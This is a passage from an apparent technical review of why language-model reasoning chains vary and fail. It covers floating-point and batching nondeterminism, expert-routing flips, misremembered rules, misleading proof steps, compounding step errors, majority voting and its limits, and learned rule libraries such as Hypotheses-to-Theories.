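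The evidence comes from small models and short chains. Continuations were limited to 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model, while current reasoning models may write tens of thousands. Every question had four answer options. Because the resampling was done by sentence, we can't tell which token within a sentence made the difference. It is still unknown whether long chains from large models are equally smooth.

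### Why greedy decoding still varies

Greedy decoding should take the same branch at every fork, but rounding errors can change which token ranks highest. These errors depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model adds long rows of numbers with this kind of rounding many times for every token.

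*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, explains how a user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When many requests are batched together, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can add up a whole row by itself, but when there are few, the software may split a row among several cores to keep them busy and then add the partial sums. The paper disputes the common explanation that replies vary because a GPU does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order its cores finish. The calculations that produce text normally don't depend on which core finishes first, and an identical batch of requests gives an identical result.

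The company tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were the same. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 replies in a speed test on a smaller model.

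*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes different outputs at temperature 0 depending on whether a prompt runs alone or in a batch. But when *Instability Floors* (2026) ran four models locally at temperature 0, the variation vanished for three and nearly vanished for the fourth. A small amount remained for a model hosted by an outside company.

A user who requests temperature 0 does not always get greedy decoding. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, accepted the setting without warning for OpenAI reasoning models that do not support it. The models continued sampling as usual.

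### A tiny difference between two tied tokens

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded a case in which rounding swapped the top two tokens. They ran the same question with greedy decoding on different hardware set-ups, using BF16, a common number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. These were the leading candidates at the point where two of the answers parted:

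| | "know" | "have" | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 49.75% | 43.91% | "know" |
| Second answer | 46.64% | 46.65% | "have" |

A gap of almost 6 percentage points is a near-tie in BF16. A difference of 0.125 between the two scores produces this gap when the scores are converted into probabilities. That difference is exactly one BF16 rounding step for numbers between 16 and 32, so rounding one score to the neighbouring value is enough to erase the lead.

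Yuan and colleagues tested 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved a set of 500 mathematics problems in BF16, its outputs diverged across the set-ups on over 90% of the problems. In FP32, which keeps about seven digits, they diverged on 2.2%. Accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across the set-ups in BF16. On AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition, the standard deviation was 9 points, but that test has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three answers. Reasoning models have more opportunities to diverge because their chains are long and their two most likely next tokens often have similar probabilities.

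Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how close the top two tokens' scores have to be for the texts to diverge. They kept the hardware fixed and switched between two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. This is a change of settings rather than run-to-run variation, but near-ties have the same effect in both cases. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts produced different texts in the two formats. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point where the texts diverged. In a comparison group of prompts whose texts stayed the same, the typical gap between the top two scores was 5.9.

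Du and colleagues then recalculated the final scores in FP32, but only for the about 1% of tokens where the top two scores were almost tied. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points for the models it helped. It stopped helping at batch sizes of 8 or more, where errors from earlier in the calculation were too large to fix at the last step.

A numerical flip changes the final answer only if it happens where the reasoning can take a different path. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write short programs in both formats, only 26% of the texts were identical, but 98% of the programs had the same test result. On math word problems, however, 19% of the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

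### When rounding picks a different expert

Near-ties can also matter inside the many large models that use a mixture-of-experts design. In these models, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts are almost tied for the last spot, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks. The token then passes through a different expert, which can change the scores by much more than the original rounding did.

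*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such swaps are. The researchers passed the same texts through two programs that run the same model, one built for generating text and one for training. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. When the researchers made the training program reuse the generation program's choices, the difference between the two programs' token probabilities fell by half, almost to the level of a model without experts. Two runs on one server would probably differ less, because they use the same software.

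Even with the same experts, the order in which the software adds their outputs can change what a text is about. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (Zhu, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which uses six routed experts per token, so there are 720 possible orders. Zhu varied only the order, at a single layer, and used greedy decoding throughout. The prompt was a Chinese sentence that means "A friend phoned yesterday". Merging orders that must give the same sum left 360 cases, of which 202 continued with news of layoffs, 113 with news of hiring and 45 with something else. These results came from a rounding scheme that differs from the model's normal one. Under a scheme that matched the normal software, the order made no difference in the cases tested. The experiment does not estimate how often order changes the text in ordinary use.

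## Which mistakes free-form chains make

A chain of thought can end in a wrong answer because the model recalls a false rule, takes a valid step that doesn't help solve the problem, or makes small errors that accumulate. Explicit rules help with some of these mistakes much more than with others. Sampling and rounding influence which chain the model produces, but they don't explain why some chains end in a wrong answer.

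### Misremembered rules

Zhu and colleagues read GPT-4's chains of thought for 100 test examples and sorted the wrong answers by cause. False rules caused 65% of the errors on kinship problems like the one about Carl, and 81% on base-16 addition.

Base 16 has sixteen digits, 0 to 9 followed by A (ten) to F (fifteen), so "10" means sixteen. The sum A6 + 94 goes wrong if the model recalls a single rule from ordinary arithmetic:

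| | With the base-16 rule | With the base-10 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand digits | 6 + 4 = A, so write A and carry nothing | 6 + 4 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1 |
| Left-hand digits | A + 9 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 | A + 9 + 1 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1 |
| Answer | 13A (correct) | 140 (wrong) |

The second step in the right-hand column is correct base-16 arithmetic, but it starts from a carry that shouldn't be there.

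GPT-4 could evidently add digit by digit, since it got 99.1% of base-10 sums right. But it got only about 73% right in base 16, 52% in base 9 and 49% in base 11, although the procedure is the same in every base and only the table of digit sums changes.

These counts date from 2023, and that version of GPT-4 is long out of date. The counts are also small. GPT-4 got about 27 of 100 base-16 sums wrong, so the 81% is about 22 answers. Both tasks also leave the rules unstated, which makes this kind of error more likely.

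### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A model can also fail when the question contains every rule it needs. Saparov and He (2023) studied this in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* with a test called PrOntoQA. A program generates a set of nested categories and a proof of one, three or five steps, then writes the categories and the question in simple English. In the main version, the names are nonsense words, so general knowledge doesn't help. The program also adds an irrelevant sentence, because without it the best model could guess almost every answer from the words that appeared.

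In one question, Alex is a zumpus, and the model must decide whether Alex is hot. The rules lead from zumpus to tumpus, wumpus, impus and dumpus. At that point two rules apply:

- Every dumpus is not hot.
- Dumpuses are vumpuses.

The rule about heat settles the question, but the model used the other rule, concluded that Alex is a vumpus and then a numpus, and reached a dead end. It then made up a rule, that numpuses are jompuses, and followed real rules back to where it had started. Its chain ended "Alex is feisty. True", but the correct answer was "False".

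Because the sentences follow a fixed grammar, a second program can translate the model's chain back into formal logic and check whether each step follows from earlier statements and belongs to the proof. The step to "vumpus" follows from earlier statements but doesn't belong to the proof. Saparov and He call such a step misleading.

The tests used GPT-3 models from 2022, so these results are also dated. Only the largest version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, did better than chance. On five-step questions with nonsense names, 93.2% of its steps followed strictly from what came before, and 5.9% were invalid. But when the question listed the rules in the reverse of the order the proof needed, only 54.5% of the proofs were correct. In the failed proofs, the first departure from the correct proof was far more often a misleading step than an invalid one. The model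 did better with real categories, such as cats and mammals, because it could use information from its training.

Sampling more chains hardly helped. When Saparov and He sampled 40 chains for each of 100 questions and combined them, 56% of the proofs were correct. Prompting with worked examples in which the chain backs out of a dead end gave 55%. In the failures they inspected, the model had assigned the wrong proof a higher overall probability than the right one. Such a mistake can therefore be quite consistent from run to run.

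### Reasoning models get further before they fail

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, including Saparov, studied reasoning models in a follow-up, *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025). They gave models a list of rules, a starting fact and a goal, and asked only for the next step of the proof. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to be sure which step is right.

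On an older set of path-finding puzzles with an average lookahead below 2, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek R1 scored 96%. On the new proof questions, reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at lookaheads between 10 and 64. It settled near the level of guessing, which is one half with two possible next steps and one quarter with four.

The researchers also read 20 of R1's chains on large path-finding puzzles where it had wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 overlooked a connection that the puzzle listed. In the other 5, it missed one of the branches at the start. The later steps were consistent with the omission, so R1 never corrected it. This differs from the failure in PrOntoQA because R1 did search for a path, but with part of the puzzle missing.

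A chain of thought can also contain a search that has little effect on the decision. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play a board game in which four pieces in a row win. They extracted every future move considered in the chains of 14 models, including R1, and compared two formulas for predicting the model's next move. One used the whole search, while the other looked only at the board right after each candidate move. The short-sighted formula predicted better for every model they analysed. On turns where only one formula was right, the short-sighted one was right 1,236 times and the full-search one 512 times. The result may not carry over from a board game to proofs, but it suggests that written lookahead is not reliable evidence of planning.

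*QED* (2026) describes a similar problem in mathematics, where models working on open problems tend to abandon a proof plan at the first hard step and drift from one strategy to another, without distinguishing a fixable mistake from a hopeless approach. Individual steps can also be unsound. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) found that logical violations and vague arguments were common in reasoning models' failed proofs. The 93.2% from PrOntoQA comes from proofs that repeat one simple form of inference, so it is weak evidence about steps in harder mathematics.

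Earlier models started to fail at five-step puzzles, while reasoning models start to fail at much larger ones. These studies date from May 2026 or earlier, so they can't show where the strongest current models start to fail.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a chain needs n steps, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that every step is right is

pⁿ = p × p × … × p (n times)

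| Chance that one step is right | 5 steps | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 90% | 74% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 95% |

An error rate of 2% per step is enough to put a mistake in nearly two thirds of 50-step chains. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calculates the length at which half of all chains are still free of errors as ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the accuracy per step. That length is about 34 steps at p = 0.98 and 69 at p = 0.99, so a gain of one percentage point in accuracy halves the error rate and roughly doubles the length.

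Much the same arithmetic applies to branches that a search skips. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, imagine a search through a tree of two-way choices that sometimes overlooks one of the options. If q is the chance of not overlooking an option, d the depth of the tree and m the number of solutions in it, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ

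With q = 0.9 and ten solutions, the search succeeds 99% of the time at depth 10 but only 6% of the time at depth 50, so a test made up of shallow problems would make it look almost perfect. The formula slightly overestimates the success rate because it treats the routes to the ten solutions as independent, although routes in one tree often share branches.

Models make mistakes on long problems even when they don't have to choose between rules. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests models on logic programs in which each kind of statement has only one rule that can prove it. The models had to say whether a given statement was provable, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to about depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was near chance at depth 22, and most of the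 eight models were near chance beyond depth 10.

Depth here counts levels of rules. There are many more steps than levels, because a rule often has two or more conditions and each needs its own proof. The deepest programs typically run to about 62,000 tokens. Several models increasingly answered "not provable" whatever the question. GPT-5.5 gave that answer correctly 84 times at depth 22, but only 34 of its reasoning summaries for those answers correctly identified the missing fact.

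### Errors that spread and errors that models repair

The formula pⁿ assumes that p stays constant and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to test whether p stays constant. The prompt lists words, each with a number. Every turn names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total, so the task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

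The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This held even for non-reasoning models with more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models also lost accuracy by turn 100 when the record had no errors, so length alone can also reduce accuracy.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the set-up removed their chains of thought from earlier turns, so each turn began with fresh reasoning. The experiment therefore does not show whether an early error in one long chain makes later errors in the same chain more likely.

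If p is the average step accuracy, pⁿ can underestimate the share of n-step chains with no errors when one error leads to others. For example, 100 chains of 50 steps with 100 errors in total have an average step accuracy of 98%. About 36 of the chains have no errors if the errors are independent, but 80 have none if each affected chain has five. However, a chain with five errors is probably harder to correct than a chain with one.

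Models sometimes recover from an early mistake. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) planted a wrong first step in the chains of open reasoning models and let the models continue. Accuracy typically fell by 3.7% to 11.4%, and Qwen3-235B was unaffected. If one early error always ruined the answer, accuracy would have dropped almost to zero. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that every model it tested corrected some errors, including those not specially trained for reasoning, though all except R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

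Planted errors may be easier to correct than a model's own, because a model's own errors are things it was inclined to write. In PrOntoQA, where the errors were the model's own, a chain became less likely to return to the proof the longer it had strayed. Smaller models also have trouble noticing errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle for four small open models. Even when given the error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

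Correcting errors along the way can make a large difference over a long chain. If a model with 98% accuracy per step fixes half of its errors as it goes, its effective accuracy rises to 99% per step, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 36% to 61%.

### What an explicit rule could fix

Explicit rules directly address errors that come from misremembering a rule. If correct rules had removed every error that Zhu and colleagues attributed to false rules, GPT-4's score on the base-16 sums would have risen from about 73% to 95%.

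The model still has to find the rule and use it, and it can fail to find it. Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions that required only checking whether a program contained a particular fact. The models were right 99% of the time when the program was about 130 tokens long, but only 85.5% when it was about 2,600. A long list of rules could cause the same problem.

Rules help much less with choosing the next step. In PrOntoQA every rule was already explicit, and the chain about Alex still went wrong by following a true one. A rule can establish that a step is allowed, but something else has to pick the useful step from the allowed ones. A search procedure or a solver can do this. The standard Prolog interpreter, for example, takes half a second on even the largest of the programs that the language models failed on.

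Explicit rules reduce accumulated error if they make each step more accurate, and the table above shows how much a small improvement per step matters over 50 steps. But rules don't reduce the number of inferences a problem needs, and looking up a rule at every step adds another operation that can go wrong.

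## Voting among several chains

The simplest remedy for varying answers uses no explicit rules. The model answers the same question several times, and a program takes the most common final answer and discards the reasoning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, self-consistency, to replace greedy decoding.

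One word problem is to find the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled chain, the model calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. In another, it put the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Both chains count as votes for 25, even though their steps differ.

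Voting among 40 chains per question, instead of using one, raised PaLM's accuracy on a set of school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten chains were usually enough for most of the gain. Voting did little for a model that rarely found the right answer. UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% with 40 chains. Both models are long out of date.

The scores also varied little when Wang and colleagues repeated the arithmetic tests ten times with new chains, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. By contrast, ReasonBENCH reports a very high noise figure, though that figure is doubtful.

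### Steadier, but not always truer

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain is right with probability p, independently of the others. With five chains, the majority is right if at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers. At p = 0.6 they are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to about 68%. At p = 0.4 the total is about 32%.

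| Chains per vote | Vote is right if p = 0.6 | Vote is right if p = 0.4 | Two separate votes agree, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 57% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 74% |

Voting makes the answer more consistent, but it makes the answer more likely to be correct only if the model already favours the right one. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one needs only to be the most common. If 40% of chains end in the right answer, "nephew", and the rest split evenly among "cousin", "uncle" and "brother", a vote over many chains will almost always give "nephew".

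A large vote finds the most probable final answer, which greedy decoding can miss, as it did with the question about the American actress.

### When the chains share an error

Whether voting helps depends on how a model's errors are spread across questions, as well as on its average accuracy. If the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, voting will raise its score. If it is always right on 60 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other 40, its score will stay at 60%.

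*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between. If N voters are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between whether one voter is right and whether another is, the variance of the share of right votes is

p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If each chain answers correctly with probability p = 0.6, a single vote has a variance of 0.24. Averaging five independent votes reduces the variance to 0.048. If the votes have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five reduces it only to 0.144, and no number of votes can bring it below 0.12.

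In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how voting affects individual questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions 64 times each. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. If a model answers a question correctly one time in five, voting can make it almost always wrong on that question.

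Reasoning models make fewer errors, but their errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. For the smaller model on 500 competition mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning on. It rose in all ten combinations of model and test. But reasoning reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the chains were right, from 37% to 14% on average. In a comparison of eight models on the mathematics problems, voting among eight chains raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, about a quarter of the possible improvement in each group.

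Agreement is therefore weak evidence on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an analysis of 265,000 sampled answers, in which 48% of the high-agreement results on graduate science questions were wrong in one set of runs. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (Jourlin, 2026) reports that, on 181 hard questions, GPT-OSS-20B was right 21% of the time when at least four of its five answers matched, but 31% of the time when agreement was moderate. However, a smaller model had repeatedly got these 181 questions wrong, so the set probably contains an unusual number with a tempting wrong answer.

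Using different models doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Part of that gap may come from giving weaker models an equal vote.

### Giving more weight to answers that reappear

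Giving some chains more weight than others might improve the vote. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five tests. Each used signs of confidence from chains the model had already written, such as the probabilities of the answer tokens. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* describes a vote that uses new text to weight the answers. The program cuts each chain after 75% of its length and has the model write a new ending. An answer that appears in both the original and new endings gets a weight of 1. In the version with the strongest weighting, an answer that appears in only one of them gets 1/8.

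Suppose ten chains about Carl give "cousin" five times, "nephew" twice and other answers three times. When each chain is given a new ending, both "nephew" chains repeat their answer, but only one "cousin" chain does. The other new endings give neither answer. "Nephew" then has a weight of 2, and "cousin" has 1 + 4/8 = 1.5. "Nephew" wins, although "cousin" is more common among all 20 endings.

The study tested five open reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-style science problems. GPT-OSS-120B's correct answers to the science problems reappeared 66% of the time, and its wrong answers 22% of the time. For Nemotron2-9B, the figures were much closer, at 45% and 37.5%.

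Prefix consistency needed fewer tokens than plain voting to reach almost the same accuracy as a very large plain vote, with a median saving of 4.6 times and a maximum of 21 times. These ratios describe the last, slowest part of the improvement. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, plain voting needed about 45,000 tokens for three quarters of its total gain and 2.5 million for 99% of it. Prefix consistency used only about a third fewer tokens at the lower target, but 21 times fewer at the higher one. On one competition where Nemotron3-30B already scored 90% with a single chain, prefix consistency used more tokens than plain voting.

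The paper also proves that, with only two possible answers, the weighting can make a correct minority answer win if correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones. That condition is hard to meet. The old and new endings both continue the same text, so switches from correct to wrong should be about as common as switches from wrong to correct. If correct answers are the minority, the same number of switches affects a larger share of them, so they reappear less often than wrong ones. The method probably works best when the wrong answers differ from one another, as they can in competition problems without answer options.

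### Spending more effort on unstable questions

Derailer-Rerailer saves effort by checking only the questions on which a model's answers vary. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Derailer-Rerailer*, divide the work into two stages. The Derailer asks the question a few times and accepts the answer if every reply agrees. Otherwise, the Rerailer builds a new chain:

1. The model writes two candidates for the next step.
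2. It compares them twice, with their order reversed the second time, because order can bias its choice.
3. If the same candidate wins both comparisons, the program keeps that one. If the result is split, it keeps both and continues two chains.
4. At the end, the program chooses the chain whose steps won the most comparisons.

The researchers tested three models on mathematical, symbolic and commonsense questions. The table gives average accuracy, with the reported number of tokens per question in brackets:

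| Model | One chain | Self-consistency | Derailer-Rerailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7% (108) | 79.8% (1,732) | 82.1% (592) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.0% (132) | 66.1% (1,932) | 68.1% (648) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.5% (121) | 65.6% (1,795) | 68.1% (639) |

The token counts look too low. Wan and colleagues report that about half the questions pass the first stage. Running the Rerailer on every question used 1,458 tokens per question for Claude, so running it on half should average about 729, before counting the first stage. The reported total of 592 is possible only if the unstable questions needed far fewer tokens than average. Checking half the questions also gave better results than checking all of them, which scored 80.0%, perhaps because the Rerailer replaced some correct unanimous answers with wrong ones.

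Jourlin tested a similar idea on 500 questions that require combining several facts. If fewer than four of five answers from Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, agreed, the question became a candidate for a second model. Voting with Phi-4 alone scored 49.6%. Sending a random 45% of questions to the second model raised the score to 52.4%. Choosing that 45% by disagreement instead raised it to 55.2%, so half of the gain came from choosing the unstable questions.

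Both methods accept a stable wrong answer without further checks. If the model wrongly answers "cousin" five times out of five, the question never reaches the second stage.

### What the count leaves out

A vote discards information that would help someone judge the answer. Suppose three chains conclude that Carl is Ann's nephew. One uses the correct rule that a brother's son is a nephew, another uses the false rule that a brother's child is a nephew, and the third gives no reason. The vote is three to none, but it doesn't show which rules the chains used or whether any of the chains is valid.

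Wang and colleagues noticed that one chain used inexact population figures for the two cities it compared, but still correctly concluded that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States.

A consensus reasoning graph is built from agreement among the steps as well as the answers. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called CRAFT, which samples five chains and removes steps whose vocabulary differs sharply from the rest. The model then turns each chain into a graph whose points are steps and whose links show which step depends on which. The program merges the graphs, drops links with little support across the chains, and has the model write a new chain in the order that the remaining links require.

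These are the accuracies for GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, on two sets of logic problems and two of competition mathematics. The last row comes from a separate run:

| Method | FLD (logic) | ProofWriter (logic) | Omni-MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 77.0% | 84.6% | 33.7% | 44.1% |
| Self-consistency, ten chains | 78.6% | 87.0% | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| CRAFT, five chains | 83.0% | 96.2% | 55.5% | 63.2% |
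| CRAFT, one chain | 78.4% | 97.8% | 48.8% | 58.1% |

CRAFT also had the highest accuracy on three of the four sets with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but it calls the model about 18 times per problem, while voting calls it about ten times. The one-chain version should also need about ten calls, and it roughly ties with voting on three of the four sets. It can't benefit from consensus because it has no other chain to compare with, so rewriting a chain step by step apparently helps about as much as voting does. ProofWriter is the exception, but CRAFT also used an extra processing stage there, designed for that kind of problem.

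The rewritten chains scored better on automatic measures of fluency, closeness to the problem and freedom from contradiction. These measures do not establish that each step follows from its premises, which requires a logical check. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can reinforce wrong reasoning if many chains share it.

### A fair baseline for explicit rules

A method that writes more text should be compared with a vote that uses the same amount of compute. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) allowed each method at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Under these limits, self-consistency matched or beat both multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model discuss the answer, and Reflexion, in which a model criticises its earlier attempts. Methods under the same limit can still use different amounts of compute, so *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) measured how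 much each method used and compared it with repeated sampling at exactly that amount. Reflexion and Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly revises its own answer, both did worse than repeated sampling on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Voting isn't always the most accurate method. In the tests by Ling and colleagues, GPT-5.4-nano scored 94.0% on ProofWriter with Self-Refine and 87.0% with voting. The two methods used a similar number of calls. On FLD, the other set of logic problems, Self-Refine scored 62.5%, well below the score of a single chain.

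Prompts with explicit rules should also be compared with plain chains that use the same amount of computation. If a prompt with a rule library uses 3,000 tokens per question and a plain chain uses 500, the fair comparison is with a vote among six plain chains. An improvement over a single chain could be due only to the extra computation.

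## Learning a library of rules and reasoning from it

If a model misremembers a rule in most of its chains, voting can't correct the error, but looking the rule up in a library can. Writing a library by hand takes an expert, so Zhu and colleagues had the model build its own from practice questions. Their method, Hypotheses-to-Theories, builds the library in an induction stage and applies it to new questions in a deduction stage.

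### Collecting rules from practice questions

The practice questions come with answers but no rules. For kinship, the researchers used CLUTRR, a benchmark that asks how two family members are related. In its symbolic version, a question lists the relations on the path from one person to the other, such as "brother, son", and the model has to reduce them to a single relation. Each listed relation is a hop. Each inference merges two relations into one, so a question with n hops takes n − 1 inferences.

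The induction stage works like this:

1. The model answers a practice question step by step and states a rule at each inference, such as "brother's son is nephew".
2. A program finds these rules by searching the text for their sentence pattern.
3. For each rule, the program keeps a count of occurrences and a count of correct answers. The second count goes up only if the chain's final answer was right.
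4. After 2,000 questions, the program keeps the rules that pass two thresholds.

One threshold is for coverage, the number of times a rule occurs. The other is for confidence:

confidence = correct answers / occurrences

No one labels the individual rules as right or wrong, so the method assumes that a chain with a right answer probably used right rules and that a chain with a wrong answer probably contained at least one false rule. The researchers tried several thresholds for coverage and confidence and chose those that worked best on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4 on kinship, the chosen thresholds were 2 for coverage and 0.7 for confidence.

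### How a false rule gets in and a true one drops out

Here is the filter at work with those thresholds and made-up counts:

| Rule the model stated | Occurrences | Correct answers | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brother's son is a nephew | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | Yes |
| A brother's son is a cousin | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | No |
| A brother's child is a nephew | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | Yes |
| A husband's mother is a mother-in-law | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | No |
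| A wife's brother is a brother-in-law | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | No |

The filter classifies the first two rules correctly. It keeps the false rule about a brother's child because eight of the ten questions that used it happened to be about boys. It rejects the true rule about a husband's mother because three of the chains that used it also contained a false rule, and a wrong answer counts against every rule in the chain. It also rejects the last rule, which is true but appears too rarely to pass.

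Two false rules can also cancel out. For example, the path "brother, father, wife" leads to "mother". A chain that uses "a brother's father is an uncle" and then "an uncle's wife is a mother" reaches the right answer, so both rules get credit. They stay in the library only if most of the chains that use them are right by this kind of coincidence.

Short practice questions make the filter more reliable. A two-hop question requires only one inference, so a right answer is strong evidence for its rule. A ten-hop question requires nine. If the other eight inferences are each right 90% of the time, independently, a true rule will appear in a fully correct chain only 43% of the time (0.9 to the power of 8), and the filter will usually reject it. Zhu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by practising on questions with two or three hops and testing on questions with up to ten. *RLIE*, a 2025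 method, combines its rules with logistic regression, which can estimate each rule's contribution when others are present instead of giving every rule in a chain the same credit.

GPT-4's kinship library has 98 rules, and some hold in most families but not all. Under one rule, a grandmother's daughter is an aunt, but she could also be the mother. Under another, a granddaughter's father is a son, but he could be a son-in-law. These rules work partly because they match the benchmark's conventions. In *Less but Sufficient* (2026), answers derived from kinship rules were right on 2,306 of 2,307 CLUTRR questions without step-families or in-laws. Only 330 of those questions also didn't involve inferring a sibling from a shared parent, an inference that fails for half-siblings.

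Rules in ordinary language can also mean different things to different readers. *From Reasoning to Learning*, a survey of rule learning (He and Chen, 2025), gives the example "Sam is a dragon". The sentence suggests that Sam is dangerous if "dragon" has its English associations, and that Sam brings good fortune if it has its Chinese ones. A formal language fixes what follows from each statement but leaves out most background knowledge.

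### Looking a rule up

In the deduction stage, the prompt includes the whole library, with an instruction to use it whenever possible and invent rules only when necessary. The prompt's worked examples now show how to look up a rule for each inference instead of recalling one.

Even GPT-4 had trouble finding the right rule in a long list, although it usually succeeded when there were ten or fewer. The researchers therefore grouped similar rules by hand and marked the groups with XML tags, which are short labels in angle brackets. To merge "brother" and "son", the model first writes the tag for "brother", then the tag for "son" within that group, and then the rule. Each tag narrows the choice, so the model never has to pick from all 98 rules at once. It can still copy the rule incorrectly, because it generates the lookup one token at a time.

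In one test question, the path from Christine to Nicole was "mother, son, sister, grandmother". Without the library, GPT-4 correctly reduced the first three relations to "sister", but then wrote that a sister's grandmother is a great-grandmother. With the library, it wrote the correct rule, that a sister's grandmother is a grandmother, and answered correctly.

### What the library gained

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on CLUTRR, on addition in bases 16, 11 and 9, and on puzzles in which the model must work out how one list of numbers turns into another. In the puzzles, the rule is the hidden operation, such as reversing the list. These are the results for the 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5:

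| Test | Model | No library | Library of its own rules | Library of GPT-4's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | GPT-4 | 50.6% | 64.3% | same |
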